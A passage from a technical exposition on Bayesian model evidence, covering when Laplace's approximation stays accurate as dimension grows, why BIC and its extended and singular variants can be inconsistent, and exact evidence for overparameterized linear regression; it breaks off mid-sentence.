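If d grows in proportion to n, then d/√n diverges and the general bounds give no information. The known results are for particular models. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior still has an exactly Gaussian posterior, and a later section computes its evidence. For sparse linear regression, in which few coefficients are nonzero, Katsevich cites a theorem that allows d > n. The posterior then approaches a mixture of Gaussians in which each coefficient has some probability of being exactly zero.

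Katsevich cites a proof that, in logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, a maximum likelihood estimate exists with high probability when d/n is below a threshold and fails to exist above it. If a linear rule separates the two labels perfectly, the estimate does not exist, the likelihood does not decay along that rule's direction, and a flat prior gives no proper posterior. A Gaussian prior makes the posterior proper, and if the prior's precision grows in proportion to n, it also makes the posterior more nearly Gaussian.

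None of these growing-dimension theorems covers singular models, because their proofs require the matrix of second derivatives at the best parameter to be positive definite. A singular posterior is generally not Gaussian even when d is fixed. In the earlier example y = abx, the posterior spreads along both lines of optimal settings, and for a fixed a away from zero its width in b is about 1/(|a|√n). Defining a critical dimension for such models would first require a non-Gaussian limit to compare the posterior with.

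δ becomes very large when a regular model is close to singular. If the second derivative in some direction is ε and the third derivative is one, then δ is at least ε^(−3/2), which is a million for ε = 0.0001. Katsevich's bound is then small only if n is much larger than 10¹²d².

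## When does Laplace's approximation still give the marginal likelihood?

Laplace's formula, which dates from 1774, estimates the evidence from the posterior mode. Its estimate can be accurate even if the posterior is far from Gaussian. Let U(w) = nL_n(w) − log φ(w) be minus the logarithm of likelihood times prior. Let w* be the mode, where U is smallest, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of U at w*. Replacing U by its quadratic approximation at w* gives a Gaussian integral, and

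F_n ≈ U(w*) + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π.

In a regular model, ½ log det H includes BIC's (d/2) log n term. Laplace's formula also includes the prior and the curvature, so its error is usually much smaller than BIC's. For the coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, the error is 0.0075 nats. For 10,000 such coins, the errors add up to the 75 nats mentioned earlier.

When d is fixed, Laplace's approximation to the evidence has a relative error of order 1/n. Bilodeau, Tang and Stringer (2022) proved in *On the Tightness of the Laplace Approximation for Statistical Inference* that coin tossing and other very simple models attain this rate, so no general theorem can improve it. When d grows, the question is when the error in the log evidence stays well below one nat, since an error of one nat changes the odds between two models by a factor of 2.7.

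### The first correction

Use the last section's coordinates x, in which the mode is at zero and the curvature of U is the identity matrix. Let T_ijk and Q_ijkl be the third and fourth derivatives of U there. The exact evidence is Laplace's value times the average of exp(−C − R) over a standard Gaussian, where C = (1/6) Σ T_ijk x_i x_j x_k and R = (1/24) Σ Q_ijkl x_i x_j x_k x_l, plus higher terms. To first order, the logarithm of that average is ½E[C²] − E[R], because C averages to zero. Evaluating the Gaussian averages gives

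log(exact/Laplace) ≈ (1/12) Σ T_ijk² + (1/8) Σ_i (Σ_j T_ijj)² − (1/8) Σ Q_iijj.

In *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, Katsevich (2024) derives the same three terms and bounds their size. For n independent data points, each entry of T is of order n^(−1/2) and each entry of Q is of order 1/n. The quartic sum runs over two indices, so it is of order d²/n. The first cubic sum runs over three, so counting its terms suggests order d³/n. Shun and McCullagh used this count to argue that Laplace's formula fails for generalized linear models unless d³/n is small.

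But the two cubic sums add up to 1/72 of the last section's mean square, which is at most 15d²‖T‖². If ‖T‖ is of order n^(−1/2), they are at most of order d²/n. Counting three indices overestimates them because the entries of T cannot all be large. Fixing the first index leaves a d × d matrix whose eigenvalues are at most ‖T‖ in absolute value, so its squared entries sum to at most d‖T‖². There are d such matrices, so the squared entries of T sum to at most d²‖T‖². For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, and with the labels replaced by their expected values, Katsevich proves that the whole correction is at most a constant times d²/n with high probability.

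### An exact example

For counts over d cells with a Dirichlet prior, the evidence is a ratio of gamma functions. Let a_j be the count in cell j plus the prior's pseudo-count (one per cell for a uniform prior), and let n be the sum of the a_j. Apart from factors that come from the prior alone, the evidence is

Γ(a_1) ⋯ Γ(a_d)/Γ(n).

The d cell probabilities ψ_j sum to one, which leaves d − 1 free parameters. Take these to be the logits log(ψ_j/ψ_d). The mode is then at ψ_j = a_j/n, and det H = (a_1 ⋯ a_d)/n, as Bilodeau and colleagues calculate for the uniform prior. Substituting both into Laplace's formula gives the expression above with every gamma function replaced by Stirling's approximation, Γ(a) ≈ √(2π/a) (a/e)^a. Stirling's approximation is too small by a factor of about e^(1/(12a)), so Laplace's log evidence is too low by

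Σ 1/(12a_j) − 1/(12n).

If each cell has a_j = n/d, this equals (d² − 1)/(12n), or about d²/(12n). The next term in Stirling's series is −1/(360a³) per cell. The table uses n = 10,000, and its last column is an estimate from the posterior's skewness.

| Cells d | Error of Laplace's formula (nats) | Error after the first correction (nats) | Total variation distance from posterior to Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
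| 10 | 0.0008 | below 10⁻⁶ | about 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.08 | below 10⁻⁶ | about 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 0.003 | close to 1 |

With 1,000 cells, the posterior looks almost nothing like the Gaussian, but Laplace's approximation with one extra term still gives the log evidence to within 0.003 nats.

The general bound overestimates the error in this example because T is nearly diagonal. Each cell has n/d counts, so ‖T‖² is about d/n, and the bound d²‖T‖² allows an error of order d³/n.

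### Why the two kinds of accuracy differ

Even without a correction term, Laplace's method can approximate the posterior well but the evidence poorly, or vice versa. Suppose 10,000 coins are each tossed 10,000 times, with a uniform prior on each coin's chance of heads. If every coin comes up heads exactly half the time, the total variation distance between the posterior and its Gaussian approximation is about 0.01, but Laplace's log evidence is off by 0.75 nats. If every coin comes up heads 839 times, the distance is above 0.9, but the log evidence is off by less than 0.001 nats.

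The posterior density is the Gaussian density times exp(−C − R), rescaled to integrate to one. Rescaling removes anything that is the same for all x, so the total variation distance depends on how much C + R varies between draws. The evidence depends on averages over the draws, including E[R] and E[C²]. At half heads, C is zero, and R varies little but averages 0.75. At 839 heads, C varies a lot, and ½E[C²] happens to cancel E[R].

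### Beyond d² = n

If d grows faster than √n, the first correction can itself grow. Katsevich and Katsevich (2026), in *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold*, proved that further corrections then restore accuracy:

log(exact/Laplace) = b_1/n + b_2/n² + … + b_(L−1)/n^(L−1) + O(d^(L+1)/n^L),

where b_k is at most of order d^(k+1). They assume a unique minimum with an invertible Hessian, derivatives whose norms do not grow with d, and some growth of the loss far from the minimum. If d = n^0.6, the error without corrections can be of order n^0.2, and one correction reduces it to order n^(−0.2). If d = n^0.9, the theorem needs nine corrections.

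The proof changes coordinates until the exponent is quadratic. Substituting x_i = t_i − (1/6) Σ T_ijk t_j t_k cancels the cubic term. The logarithm of the substitution's Jacobian adds new cubic and higher terms, but these are smaller by a factor of d/n. Another substitution removes them and leaves even smaller terms. After enough substitutions, completing the square gives the integral.

Expanding the logarithm of the integral, rather than the integral itself, is essential. For Katsevich's example U = n(½‖w‖² + ‖w‖⁴/24), with d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the exact integral is 0.016 times Laplace's value. A series for this ratio begins 1 − 4.2 + 8.8 − 12.4, and its large terms must nearly cancel to give 0.016. The series for the ratio's logarithm begins −4.175 + 0.070, and these two terms give the logarithm to within 0.002 nats.

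A similar correction works for the posterior. Katsevich multiplies the Gaussian by one plus a cubic polynomial, which reduces the total variation error from order d/√n to order d²/n. Katsevich and Katsevich instead pass Gaussian samples through an explicit polynomial map and obtain an error of order d^(L+1)/n^L.

These expansions stop working when d is proportional to n, because the posterior no longer concentrates near its mode. In the Dirichlet example with one count per cell, Stirling's formula is off by 0.081 nats per cell, or 811 nats for 10,000 cells. The best truncation of its series still leaves an error of about 0.0003 nats per cell, so the total error grows in proportion to n however many terms one adds.

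### Many covariates, few at a time

In sparse regression, the number of covariates D can exceed n, but each candidate model J uses only |J| of them, up to a limit q. There are roughly D^q candidate models, so an approximation that fails for only a small fraction of them could still select the wrong one. Barber, Drton and Tan (2015), in *Laplace approximation in high-dimensional Bayesian regression*, proved that, with high probability, every candidate satisfies

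evidence of J = Laplace's value × (1 ± c√(|J|³ log³ n / n)).

The theorem covers generalized linear models such as logistic regression. It requires n to be at least a constant times q³ max(log D, log³ n). The true coefficient vector must have bounded length, and the priors must be smooth. For every set of up to 2q covariates, the curvature per data point must lie between fixed positive bounds and change slowly with the coefficients.

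This bound is much looser than d²/n. Ignoring the constant c, a model with ten covariates has a bound of 8.8 at n = 10,000 and 0.25 at n = 10⁸. The factor |J|³ appears because the proof assumes the worst possible cubic error at every point within √(5|J| log n) posterior standard deviations of the maximum likelihood estimate. But the result covers all the candidate models at once. The result allows D > n only because each model has far fewer parameters than data points.

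### Counting only the directions that the data determine

A Gaussian prior with precision matrix G² adds G² to the likelihood's second-derivative matrix, so H includes both. Suppose that both matrices are diagonal, with entries h_i from the likelihood and g_i from the prior. A natural effective dimension is

d_eff = Σ h_i/(h_i + g_i).

A direction adds nearly one to d_eff if the data determine it and nearly zero if the prior does. For the earlier two-scale model with 10,000 parameters, d_eff is exactly 2λ(n), which is about 20 at a million data points.

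*A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) bounds the total variation error by a product τ(M) · d_eff(M) for any matrix M in a broad class. After rescaling M, d_eff(M) is the trace of H^(−1)M². τ(M) is the largest third derivative of U near the mode, over directions u with ‖Mu‖ = 1. A larger M lowers τ and raises d_eff, so one can choose M to make the product small. Setting M² = H makes d_eff the full dimension d, and setting M² to the likelihood's second-derivative matrix makes it the sum above, up to normalisation. Earlier work by Spokoiny used the second choice but had d_eff^(3/2) in the bound.

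One application of the theorem is recovering a function from n noisy measurements of a smoothed version of it. The likelihood's curvature for the k-th coefficient is about n/k^(2β), where β measures the smoothing, and the prior precision is k^(2γ). With β = γ = 1, the prior outweighs the data beyond k = n^(1/4), so at n = 10,000 the data determine only about ten coefficients. Under mild conditions on β and γ, the resulting error bound does not depend on d.

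That theorem is about the posterior, but the same weights also help bound corrections to the evidence. A Gaussian prior has no third or fourth derivatives, so T and Q come from the likelihood alone. If these derivatives are bounded relative to M, each index in the three correction sums carries a weight of at most one, and the weights add up to d_eff. The first correction is then of order d_eff²/n. A complete bound on the evidence would also need to control the later terms.

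### Zero eigenvalues

At a singular minimum, some eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian are zero. With a flat prior, this makes det H zero, so Laplace's formula gives an infinite evidence. The corrections are undefined too, because the coordinates x require dividing by the square roots of the eigenvalues. Laplace's series also can't match how the integral depends on n. For the loss w⁴, the integral decays like n^(−1/4), while Laplace's series for one parameter is n^(−1/2) times a power series in 1/n.

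A Gaussian prior makes H invertible, but Laplace's approximation can still fail. For the loss w⁴ with a unit Gaussian prior, H = 1 at every n, and Laplace's formula gives an excess free energy of zero. At n = 10,000 the exact value is 2.63 nats, and the first correction would raise Laplace's value by 3n, or 30,000 nats. For the loss ½εw² + w⁴ with a flat prior, the first correction has size 3/(nε²), so when ε = 0.01 the formula is accurate only if n is much larger than 30,000.

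If the minima form a smooth curve, one can apply Laplace's formula across the curve and integrate along it. For (ab)², the integral over b at fixed a is about √(π/n)/|a|. The integral of this over a diverges logarithmically at a = 0, where the two lines of minima cross. The Gaussian approximation across the line fails once |a| is below about 1/√n, and cutting the integral off there gives a factor of log n, which produces the −log log n term in Watanabe's formula.

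Zero eigenvalues also appear whenever d exceeds n in a generalized linear model, even if the expected loss is regular. The likelihood's second-derivative matrix is a sum of n matrices of rank one, one for each data point, so at least d − n of its eigenvalues are zero. Let s_1, …, s_n be the others, some of which may also be zero, and give every parameter a Gaussian prior with precision g. The prior's normalising constant cancels the contribution of the d − n flat directions, and the log-determinant part of the penalty becomes

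½ Σ log(1 + s_i/g), summed over i from 1 to n.

This sum has n terms however large d is, so adding parameters changes the penalty only by changing the s_i and the fit. The formula is exact when the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and its value is calculated in a later section.

With other likelihoods, the error can grow in proportion to n. One example is logistic regression in which each of n data points has its own feature, with value one, every parameter has a unit Gaussian prior, and any further parameters are unused. By symmetry each label has probability ½, so the free energy is n log 2, or 0.6931n. Laplace's formula gives 0.7007n. At n = 10,000 this is too high by 75 nats, about 1% of the free energy. With the first correction, the result is too low by about 14 nats.

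## Does BIC choose the right model when there are many candidate parameters?

A selection rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the smallest true model tends to one as n grows. BIC is consistent for a fixed, finite list of regular models, but it can fail if the number of parameters or candidate models grows with n. It can then pick a model that is too small, because it drops terms from the evidence, or one that is too large, because it gives every candidate the same prior probability.

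### Many groups with few observations each

Stone showed in 1979 that BIC can be inconsistent. In a version of his example, d groups have r observations each, so n = rd. Each observation is its group's mean μ_i plus unit Gaussian noise. The null model sets all the means to zero, and the alternative leaves them free. The group size r stays fixed while d grows, and τ² is the average of the μ_i².

Twice the gain in log-likelihood from freeing the means is r Σ ȳ_i², where ȳ_i is the average observation in group i. Its expected value is d(1 + rτ²), of which d comes from fitting noise. On the same doubled scale, BIC's penalty is d log n. BIC therefore picks the alternative, on average, only if

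1 + rτ² > log(rd).

The right side grows with the number of groups, while the left side stays fixed. With r = 4 and τ² = 1, the left side is 5, so BIC typically picks the right model with up to 37 groups and wrongly picks the null with more. With 10,000 groups, it favours the null by about 28,000 nats, even though the group means are typically as large as the noise.

The exact answer is easy to compute. Under a Gaussian prior with variance s² on each mean, the log Bayes factor (the log of the ratio of the two evidences) in favour of the alternative is

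−(d/2) log(1 + rs²) + ½ · rs²/(1 + rs²) · r Σ ȳ_i²,

and its expected value is

(d/2) [ (1 + rτ²) · rs²/(1 + rs²) − log(1 + rs²) ].

This is of order d, with no log n factor. For 10,000 groups with r = 4 and s² = τ² = 1, it favours the alternative by about 12,000 nats.

BIC's penalty is too large because only r observations carry information about each mean. In the earlier notation, the Fisher matrix per data point is the identity divided by d, so the critical sample size N_0 is d/s² and n/N_0 stays at rs² however large n becomes. BIC drops the term ½ log det J, which here is −(d/2) log d and would cancel most of the penalty. Laplace's formula keeps this term and is exact here because the log-posterior is quadratic. *Approximations and consistency of Bayes factors as model dimension grows* (Berger, Ghosh and Mukhopadhyay, 2003) attributes Stone's counterexample to BIC being an inadequate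 approximation in this setting.

*Model Selection and Multiple Testing* (Dutta, Bogdan and Ghosh, 2015) reproduces a numerical comparison from that work, with 50 groups of two observations and a Cauchy prior. When the average of ȳ_i² is 2, four times its expected value under the null, the exact log Bayes factor is 38.5, but BIC gives −15.1. An approximation designed for high dimensions gives 38.4.

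BIC picks the right model again if the groups grow fast enough. By the inequality above, it picks the alternative as long as d is below about e^(1 + rτ²)/r. The limit is lower if the noise variance is unknown. Maruyama (2009), in *A Bayes factor with reasonable model selection consistency for ANOVA model*, finds it to be about e(1 + τ²)^r/r, with τ² measured in units of the noise variance. For ten observations per group and τ² = 1, the limit is roughly 6,000 groups if the noise variance is known and 280 if it is unknown.

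*Consistency of objective Bayes factors as the model dimension grows* (Moreno, Girón and Casella, 2010) extends the result to nested linear regressions. Suppose the extra regressors explain a fixed amount of signal per observation. BIC is consistent if d grows like n^b with b < 1, because the penalty d log n is then much smaller than the gain in fit, which grows like n. If d is proportional to n, BIC eventually always selects the smaller model, even if the larger one is true.

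### When the exact Bayes factor also fails

The exact Bayes factor has a blind spot too. In the grouped-means example it favours the alternative for large d only if

1 + rτ² > (1 + 1/(rs²)) log(1 + rs²).

For r = s = 1 this requires τ² > 2 log 2 − 1, or about 0.39. If τ² is below this value, the posterior probability of the true model tends to zero, even when computed exactly. This happens because a prior with variance 1 spreads its weight over means larger than the real ones, so setting every mean to zero predicts the data better.

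The cause is therefore the prior on the parameters, and a better prior removes the problem. If s² = τ², the condition becomes rs² > log(1 + rs²), which always holds. Nobody knows τ² in advance, but one can average over s². The average is dominated by values near τ², which give

log Bayes factor ≈ (d/2) (rτ² − log(1 + rτ²)),

minus a cost of order log d for not knowing s². This is positive for every τ² > 0. Berger and colleagues proved that such mixtures are consistent under both models if they include arbitrarily small prior variances. One of their examples is the Cauchy prior in the comparison above. A mixture that only allows variances of at least 1 still fails below 0.39 when r = 1.

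For regression, Moreno and colleagues study intrinsic priors, a default choice derived from the idea of a small training sample. When d grows in proportion to n, the resulting Bayes factor is consistent except when the true model is close to the null. The region of inconsistency extends to a signal per observation of 0.37 times the noise variance when n = 2d, and 0.18 times when n = 10d.

### Many irrelevant predictors

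The opposite error appears when there are many possible predictors and few or none of them matter. Take D uncorrelated predictors, each scaled to have mean square one, unit noise variance, and a response that is pure noise. Including a predictor raises twice the log-likelihood by a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, and BIC includes it if this gain exceeds log n. The expected number of irrelevant predictors that enter is

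D · P(χ²₁ > log n) ≈ D √(2/(πn log n)).

For D = n = 10,000, the exact tail probability is 0.0024, so about 24 parameters enter the model. For D = n = 1,000,000, about 200 do. This number tends to zero only if D grows more slowly than √(n log n).

This time BIC approximates the evidence well. Under a unit Gaussian prior on the coefficient, the exact log Bayes factor for adding one predictor is very close to ½(χ² − log n), so exact calculation would select nearly the same 24 predictors. The problem comes from the prior over models, which gives all 2^D subsets equal probability and so assumes that each predictor matters with probability ½, independently of the others. With 10,000 predictors, this prior puts almost all of its weight on models with between 4,800 and 5,200 of them. The empty model, which is the true one, has a posterior probability of about e^(−260).

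Yet each comparison between the empty model and a single rival is correct with probability 0.998. Moreno, Girón and Casella therefore distinguish the consistency of Bayes factors from the consistency of posterior model probabilities in *Posterior Model Consistency in Variable Selection as the Model Dimension Grows* (2015).

If each predictor instead matters with prior probability 1/D, the threshold for including one rises from log n to about log n + 2 log D. The posterior probability of the empty model is then typically about 0.96.

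### The extended BIC

Jiahua Chen and Zehua Chen built such a correction into BIC in 2008. For a model with k of the D predictors, their extended BIC is

EBIC = −2 log(maximum likelihood) + k log n + 2γ log C(D, k),

where C(D, k) is the number of subsets of size k and γ lies between 0 and 1. The last term comes from a prior proportional to C(D, k)^(−γ). At γ = 0 all models are equally probable, and the criterion is ordinary BIC. At γ = 1 all sizes are equally probable, and the models of one size share its probability equally.

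The first predictor must now raise twice the log-likelihood by log n + 2γ log D. The table shows the effect for D = n = 10,000. Its last column gives the chance that a relevant predictor with a coefficient of 0.04 passes the same threshold.

| γ | Threshold | Irrelevant predictors above it | Chance for a coefficient of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 | 24 | 83% |
| ½ | 18.4 | 0.18 | 39% |
| 1 | 27.6 | 0.0015 | 10% |

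If D = n^κ, the expected number of irrelevant predictors above the threshold is of order n^(κ(1−γ) − ½), up to a logarithmic factor. This number goes to zero as n grows if γ > 1 − 1/(2κ), which is the consistency condition that *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) quotes from Chen and Chen. Ordinary BIC meets this condition only if κ < ½. If D is proportional to n, γ must exceed ½, and if D = n², γ must exceed ¾.

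Consistency also requires that dropping a covariate from the smallest true model substantially lowers the likelihood. *Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models* (2011) describes this as a condition on the design matrix. Chen and Chen extended their result to generalized linear models with fixed covariates under such conditions.

*Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2022) points out that the extended BIC is inconsistent when the sample size n is fixed, even as the noise variance tends to zero. When the noise variance is unknown, the fit term is n times the log of the residual variance. An irrelevant predictor lowers the residual variance by a proportion whose distribution does not depend on the noise level, so reducing the noise does not lower the chance of including it by mistake.

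The early theorems kept the number of relevant predictors fixed. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, proved consistency when that number grows too. For generalized linear models, Barber and colleagues allow D = n^κ candidates and models with up to n^ψ predictors, where ψ is below both ⅓ and κ. The coefficients may shrink as n grows, but not too fast, and the condition on γ becomes

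γ > 1 − (1 − 2ψ)/(2(κ − ψ)).

For D = n and models with up to n^(1/4) predictors, γ must exceed ⅔. They use their uniform Laplace bound for sparse models to prove the same consistency for exact evidence combined with this prior. So in this setting the prior over models corrects for the many candidates, whether one computes the evidence exactly or approximately.

The same idea works for other kinds of parameter. *Covariance Model with General Linear Structure and Divergent Parameters* (2022) applies it to choosing the components of a covariance matrix. *Extended Bayesian Information Criteria for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Foygel and Drton, 2010) applies it to graphs in which a missing edge between two variables means they are independent given all the others. With D variables there are about D²/2 possible edges, so the extra term for a graph with k edges is 4γk log D, and the condition becomes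 γ > 1 − 1/(4κ).

However, their theorem doesn't cover D > n. Even when the signal strength stays fixed, it assumes that (D + 2q) log D is much smaller than n, where q is the largest number of edges allowed. It also restricts the search to decomposable graphs, in which every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut edge.

Foygel and Drton also ran simulations with n from 100 to 800 and from 10 to about 100 variables, and took their candidate graphs from a standard penalised fit. When each variable was linked to its two nearest neighbours on either side and D grew like n^0.9 or faster, the share of false edges under ordinary BIC increased with n. With γ = ½, the share was low and fell as n grew, but the method found fewer of the true edges. They regard ½ as a good compromise but leave open which value is best at finite n.

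### The singular BIC

For singular models, the (d/2) log n term is wrong even when d is fixed. Drton and Plummer (2013) show this in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* by simulating the evidence of a three-parameter mixture of two normal distributions, at sample sizes from 50 to 100. The slope of the penalty against log n was 1.49 when the data came from a real two-part mixture, close to d/2 = 1.5, but 0.81 when the data came from a single normal distribution, close to the learning coefficient of 0.75.

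We cannot simply replace d/2 with λ, because λ depends on the unknown true distribution. Consider a linear map from three covariates to five responses, with a coefficient matrix of unknown rank. If the true rank is 1, the rank-1 model has λ = 7/2, half its dimension. If the true rank is 0, the same model has λ = 3/2, so we would need to know the true rank to compute the penalty.

Drton and Plummer average over the possibilities. Let λ_ij and m_ij be the learning coefficient and multiplicity of model i when the truth is a typical member of its submodel j. For each pair, define an approximate evidence

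L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × (log n)^(m_ij − 1) / n^(λ_ij).

The evidence L_i of model i should be an average of the L_ij, weighted by how probable each submodel is given the data. Those probabilities depend on the evidences themselves, so the L_i have to satisfy

Σ (L_i − L_ij) L_j = 0, summed over j from the submodels of i, including i itself.

For the smallest model this gives L_0 = L_00. Each larger model requires solving one quadratic equation, which has exactly one positive solution, L_i. The singular BIC is log L_i. For a regular model it equals BIC, and its penalty is never larger than BIC's.

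For the example with n = 100, which compares only ranks 0 and 1, the equation is L_1² + (L_0 − L_11)L_1 − L_10L_0 = 0. The table gives each criterion's score for rank 1 minus its score for rank 0, in nats, so a positive number favours rank 1.

| Gain in log-likelihood from rank 1 | BIC | Singular BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −11.1 | −2.0 |
| 14 | −2.1 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 13.9 | 13.9 |

BIC selects rank 1 only if the gain exceeds 16.1 nats, while the singular BIC requires 7.6. In earlier simulations by others, BIC tended to choose too small a rank. But the singular BIC's lower threshold makes false positives more likely. In pure noise, the top singular value alone gives a gain above 7.6 nats in roughly one sample in ten.

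Drton and Plummer prove that, under suitable conditions, the singular BIC is consistent and differs from the log evidence of a true model by a bounded amount. Both results apply to a finite set of models that stays fixed as n grows, and both leave Watanabe's remainder unspecified. The default version gives all models equal prior probability, so a long list of candidates would cause the same problem as with ordinary BIC. Other priors can be used in the equations, including the one behind the extended BIC, but the consistency theorems do not cover a list of models that grows with n.

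The method also needs λ_ij, which Kurumadani notes generally takes a separate analysis to find for each model. Drton and Plummer allow bounds on λ_ij instead, so one could use upper bounds for three-layer networks where exact values are missing.

Existing theorems for regular models allow the dimension to grow, but they cover only candidates with no more parameters than data points. Choosing among models that interpolate their data requires other criteria.

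## What is the evidence of a linear model with more features than data?

For linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the evidence has an exact formula for every n and d, so we can check directly what happens to the (d/2) log n term when d exceeds n.

### The exact evidence

Let the n inputs be the rows of an n × d matrix X, and let y = Xw + noise. The noise has variance σ², and each of the d weights has an independent Gaussian prior with variance τ². Given X, the labels are the sum of two independent Gaussian vectors, Xw with covariance τ²XXᵀ and the noise with covariance σ²I. So y is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance σ²I + τ²XXᵀ, and

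F_n = ½ yᵀ(σ²I + τ²XXᵀ)^(−1) y + ½ log det(σ²I + τ²XXᵀ) + (n/2) log 2π.

*Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) uses this form. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao, 2026) uses the d × d matrix XᵀX instead. The two forms are equal because XXᵀ and XᵀX have the same nonzero eigenvalues.

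The posterior mean minimises ‖y − Xw‖²/(2σ²) + ‖w‖²/(2τ²). Multiplying by 2σ² turns this into the ridge regression objective

‖y − Xw‖² + ρ‖w‖², with ρ = σ²/τ².

The ridge penalty is therefore the noise variance divided by the prior variance.

Now suppose that the true function is zero and σ² = 1, so that y is pure noise. Subtract the loss at the best parameter, w_0 = 0, and average over the noise. The expected excess free energy is

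½ Σ [log(1 + τ²s) − τ²s/(1 + τ²s)],

where s runs over the nonzero eigenvalues of XXᵀ. There are at most n of them, whatever d is. (If the true weights come from the prior instead, only the logarithm remains.)

### A thousand data points and ten thousand features

A linear model with n = 1,000 data points and d = 10,000 independent standard Gaussian features has expected excess loss K(w) = ½‖w‖². The model is therefore regular, and its learning coefficient is λ = d/2 = 5,000. The leading term of the fixed-dimension formula, (d/2) log n, is 34,539 nats.

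With τ² = 1, the eigenvalues s lie between about 4,700 and 17,300. Each contributes roughly ½(log s − 1), and the expected excess is 4,079 nats. With τ² = 1/d, τ²s lies between 0.47 and 1.73, and the expected excess is 96.6 nats. The leading term is 8 times too large in the first case and 360 times too large in the second. Adding the formula's constant terms gives 29,500 nats for the first prior and −16,500 for the second, although the expected excess cannot be negative.

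The two priors describe very different functions. With τ² = 1, the model's output at a typical input has a prior variance of 10,000, while the noise variance is one. With τ² = 1/d, the output's prior variance is also one, and the penalty hardly depends on d. Doubling the number of features to 20,000 doubles λ but changes the excess by only 0.04 nats. As d grows with n fixed, XXᵀ/d approaches the identity matrix, and the excess tends to (n/2)(log 2 − ½).

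For d = 10,000, the table gives the effective learning coefficient λ(n), which is the slope of the expected excess against log n. Both columns should therefore end at 5,000.

| n | λ(n) for τ² = 1 | λ(n) for τ² = 1/d |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,053 | 97 |
| 8,000 | 26,400 | 811 |
| 10,000 | 20,600 | 1,024 |
| 20,000 | 6,930 | 2,001 |
| 100,000 | 5,270 | 4,235 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,025 | 4,925 |

With τ² = 1, the value at n = 1,000 is close to λ only by coincidence. The expected generalization error, λ(n)/n, falls from each row to the next, but more slowly than 1/n until n gets close to d, so λ(n) first climbs to more than five times its limit. With τ² = 1/d, λ(n) approaches the limit from below and is still 15% below it at ten data points per parameter.

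This model has no singularities, and its λ is d/2. The formula fails at n = 1,000 because 1,000 data points can constrain at most 1,000 directions in weight space, while λ describes the expected loss, which depends on all 10,000 weights.

### The proportional limit

Now let n and d go to infinity with γ = d/n fixed. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, the nonzero eigenvalues x of XᵀX/n settle into the density

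√((x − a₋)(a₊ − x)) / (2πγx), between a₋ = (1 − √γ)² and a₊ = (1 + √γ)².

If γ > 1, the remaining fraction 1 − 1/γ of the eigenvalues is zero. Keep the prior variance of the output, t = τ²d, fixed as well. Integrating the excess formula against this density gives

excess/n → ½ [log(1 + v) + γ log(t/v) − 2v/(1 + v)],

where v is the posterior variance of the model's output at a new input and solves

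1/v = 1/t + 1/(γ(1 + v)).

For γ = 10 and t = 1, v is 0.951 and the limit is 0.0966 nats per data point, which matches the 96.6 nats above. *Exact results on high-dimensional linear regression via statistical physics* (Mozeika, Sheikh and colleagues, 2021) expresses the average free energy as an integral over the eigenvalue density. It also shows that the variance of the free energy per data point vanishes for Gaussian features like these, so the limit describes a typical data set as well as the average.

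When γ is small, v is close to γ, and the excess becomes

(d/2)(log(τ²n) − 1).

This is the fixed-dimension formula, including its constants. If τ² stays fixed, (d/2) log n is the leading term whenever d/n → 0, even for d = n^0.9. If τ² = 1/d, log(n/d) replaces log n, so for d = √n the leading term is half of (d/2) log n. When d is proportional to n and t is fixed, no log n term remains and the penalty is proportional to n.

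For ridge regression, the effective dimension introduced earlier becomes

d_eff = Σ s/(s + ρ) = nv/(1 + v), the second form holding in the limit when σ² = 1.

In the example, d_eff is about 1,000 for τ² = 1 and 488 for τ² = 1/d, while 2λ(n) is about 8,100 and 193, respectively. The two quantities were exactly equal in the earlier two-scale model, where each data point measured every parameter, so more data only enlarged the existing eigenvalues. Here, each new data point also adds an eigenvalue as long as n is below d.

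The prior variance also determines whether adding features improves the evidence. Hodgkinson and colleagues proved in the 2022 paper that, for large samples of normalised and uncorrelated data, the evidence improves steadily with input dimension if one tunes the prior variance to maximise it. In their simulations with a fixed prior variance, the evidence eventually got worse as the input dimension grew.

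### Bayesian duality and the interpolating information criterion

If the noise variance is unknown, BIC breaks down at d = n. Mozeika and colleagues show that the maximum likelihood estimate of the noise variance averages σ²(1 − d/n), which is zero when d = n. When d > n, a model with full-rank X fits every label exactly, and BIC is minus infinity for all such models because it contains the logarithm of the residual.

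*The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide et al., 2023) compares these models by computing the evidence as an integral over predictions instead of parameters. The likelihood depends on the parameters w only through the n predictions z on the training inputs. The prior on w induces a prior on z, called the dual prior, and integrating the likelihood over z with this prior gives the same evidence. The dual model has n unknowns instead of d. In linear regression, the dual prior is Gaussian with covariance τ²XXᵀ.

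For a criterion that compares exact fits, they let the noise variance go to zero. The evidence then becomes the dual prior's density at z = y. Let w⁺ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)^(−1)y be the shortest weight vector that fits every label. Then

F_n = ‖w⁺‖²/(2τ²) + (n/2) log(2πτ²) + ½ log det XXᵀ.

The best prior variance is τ² = ‖w⁺‖²/n. Substituting it, multiplying by 2/n and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion (IIC), for which lower is better:

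IIC = log ‖w⁺‖² + (1/n) log det XXᵀ − log n.

The first term is large if fitting the data requires large weights. The second measures sharpness, which is how strongly the predictions respond to changes in the weights. The number of parameters does not appear explicitly.

For a nonlinear model, such as a neural network with one output, the matrix A of derivatives of the n predictions with respect to the parameters replaces X. With R = −log φ for the prior φ, the criterion is

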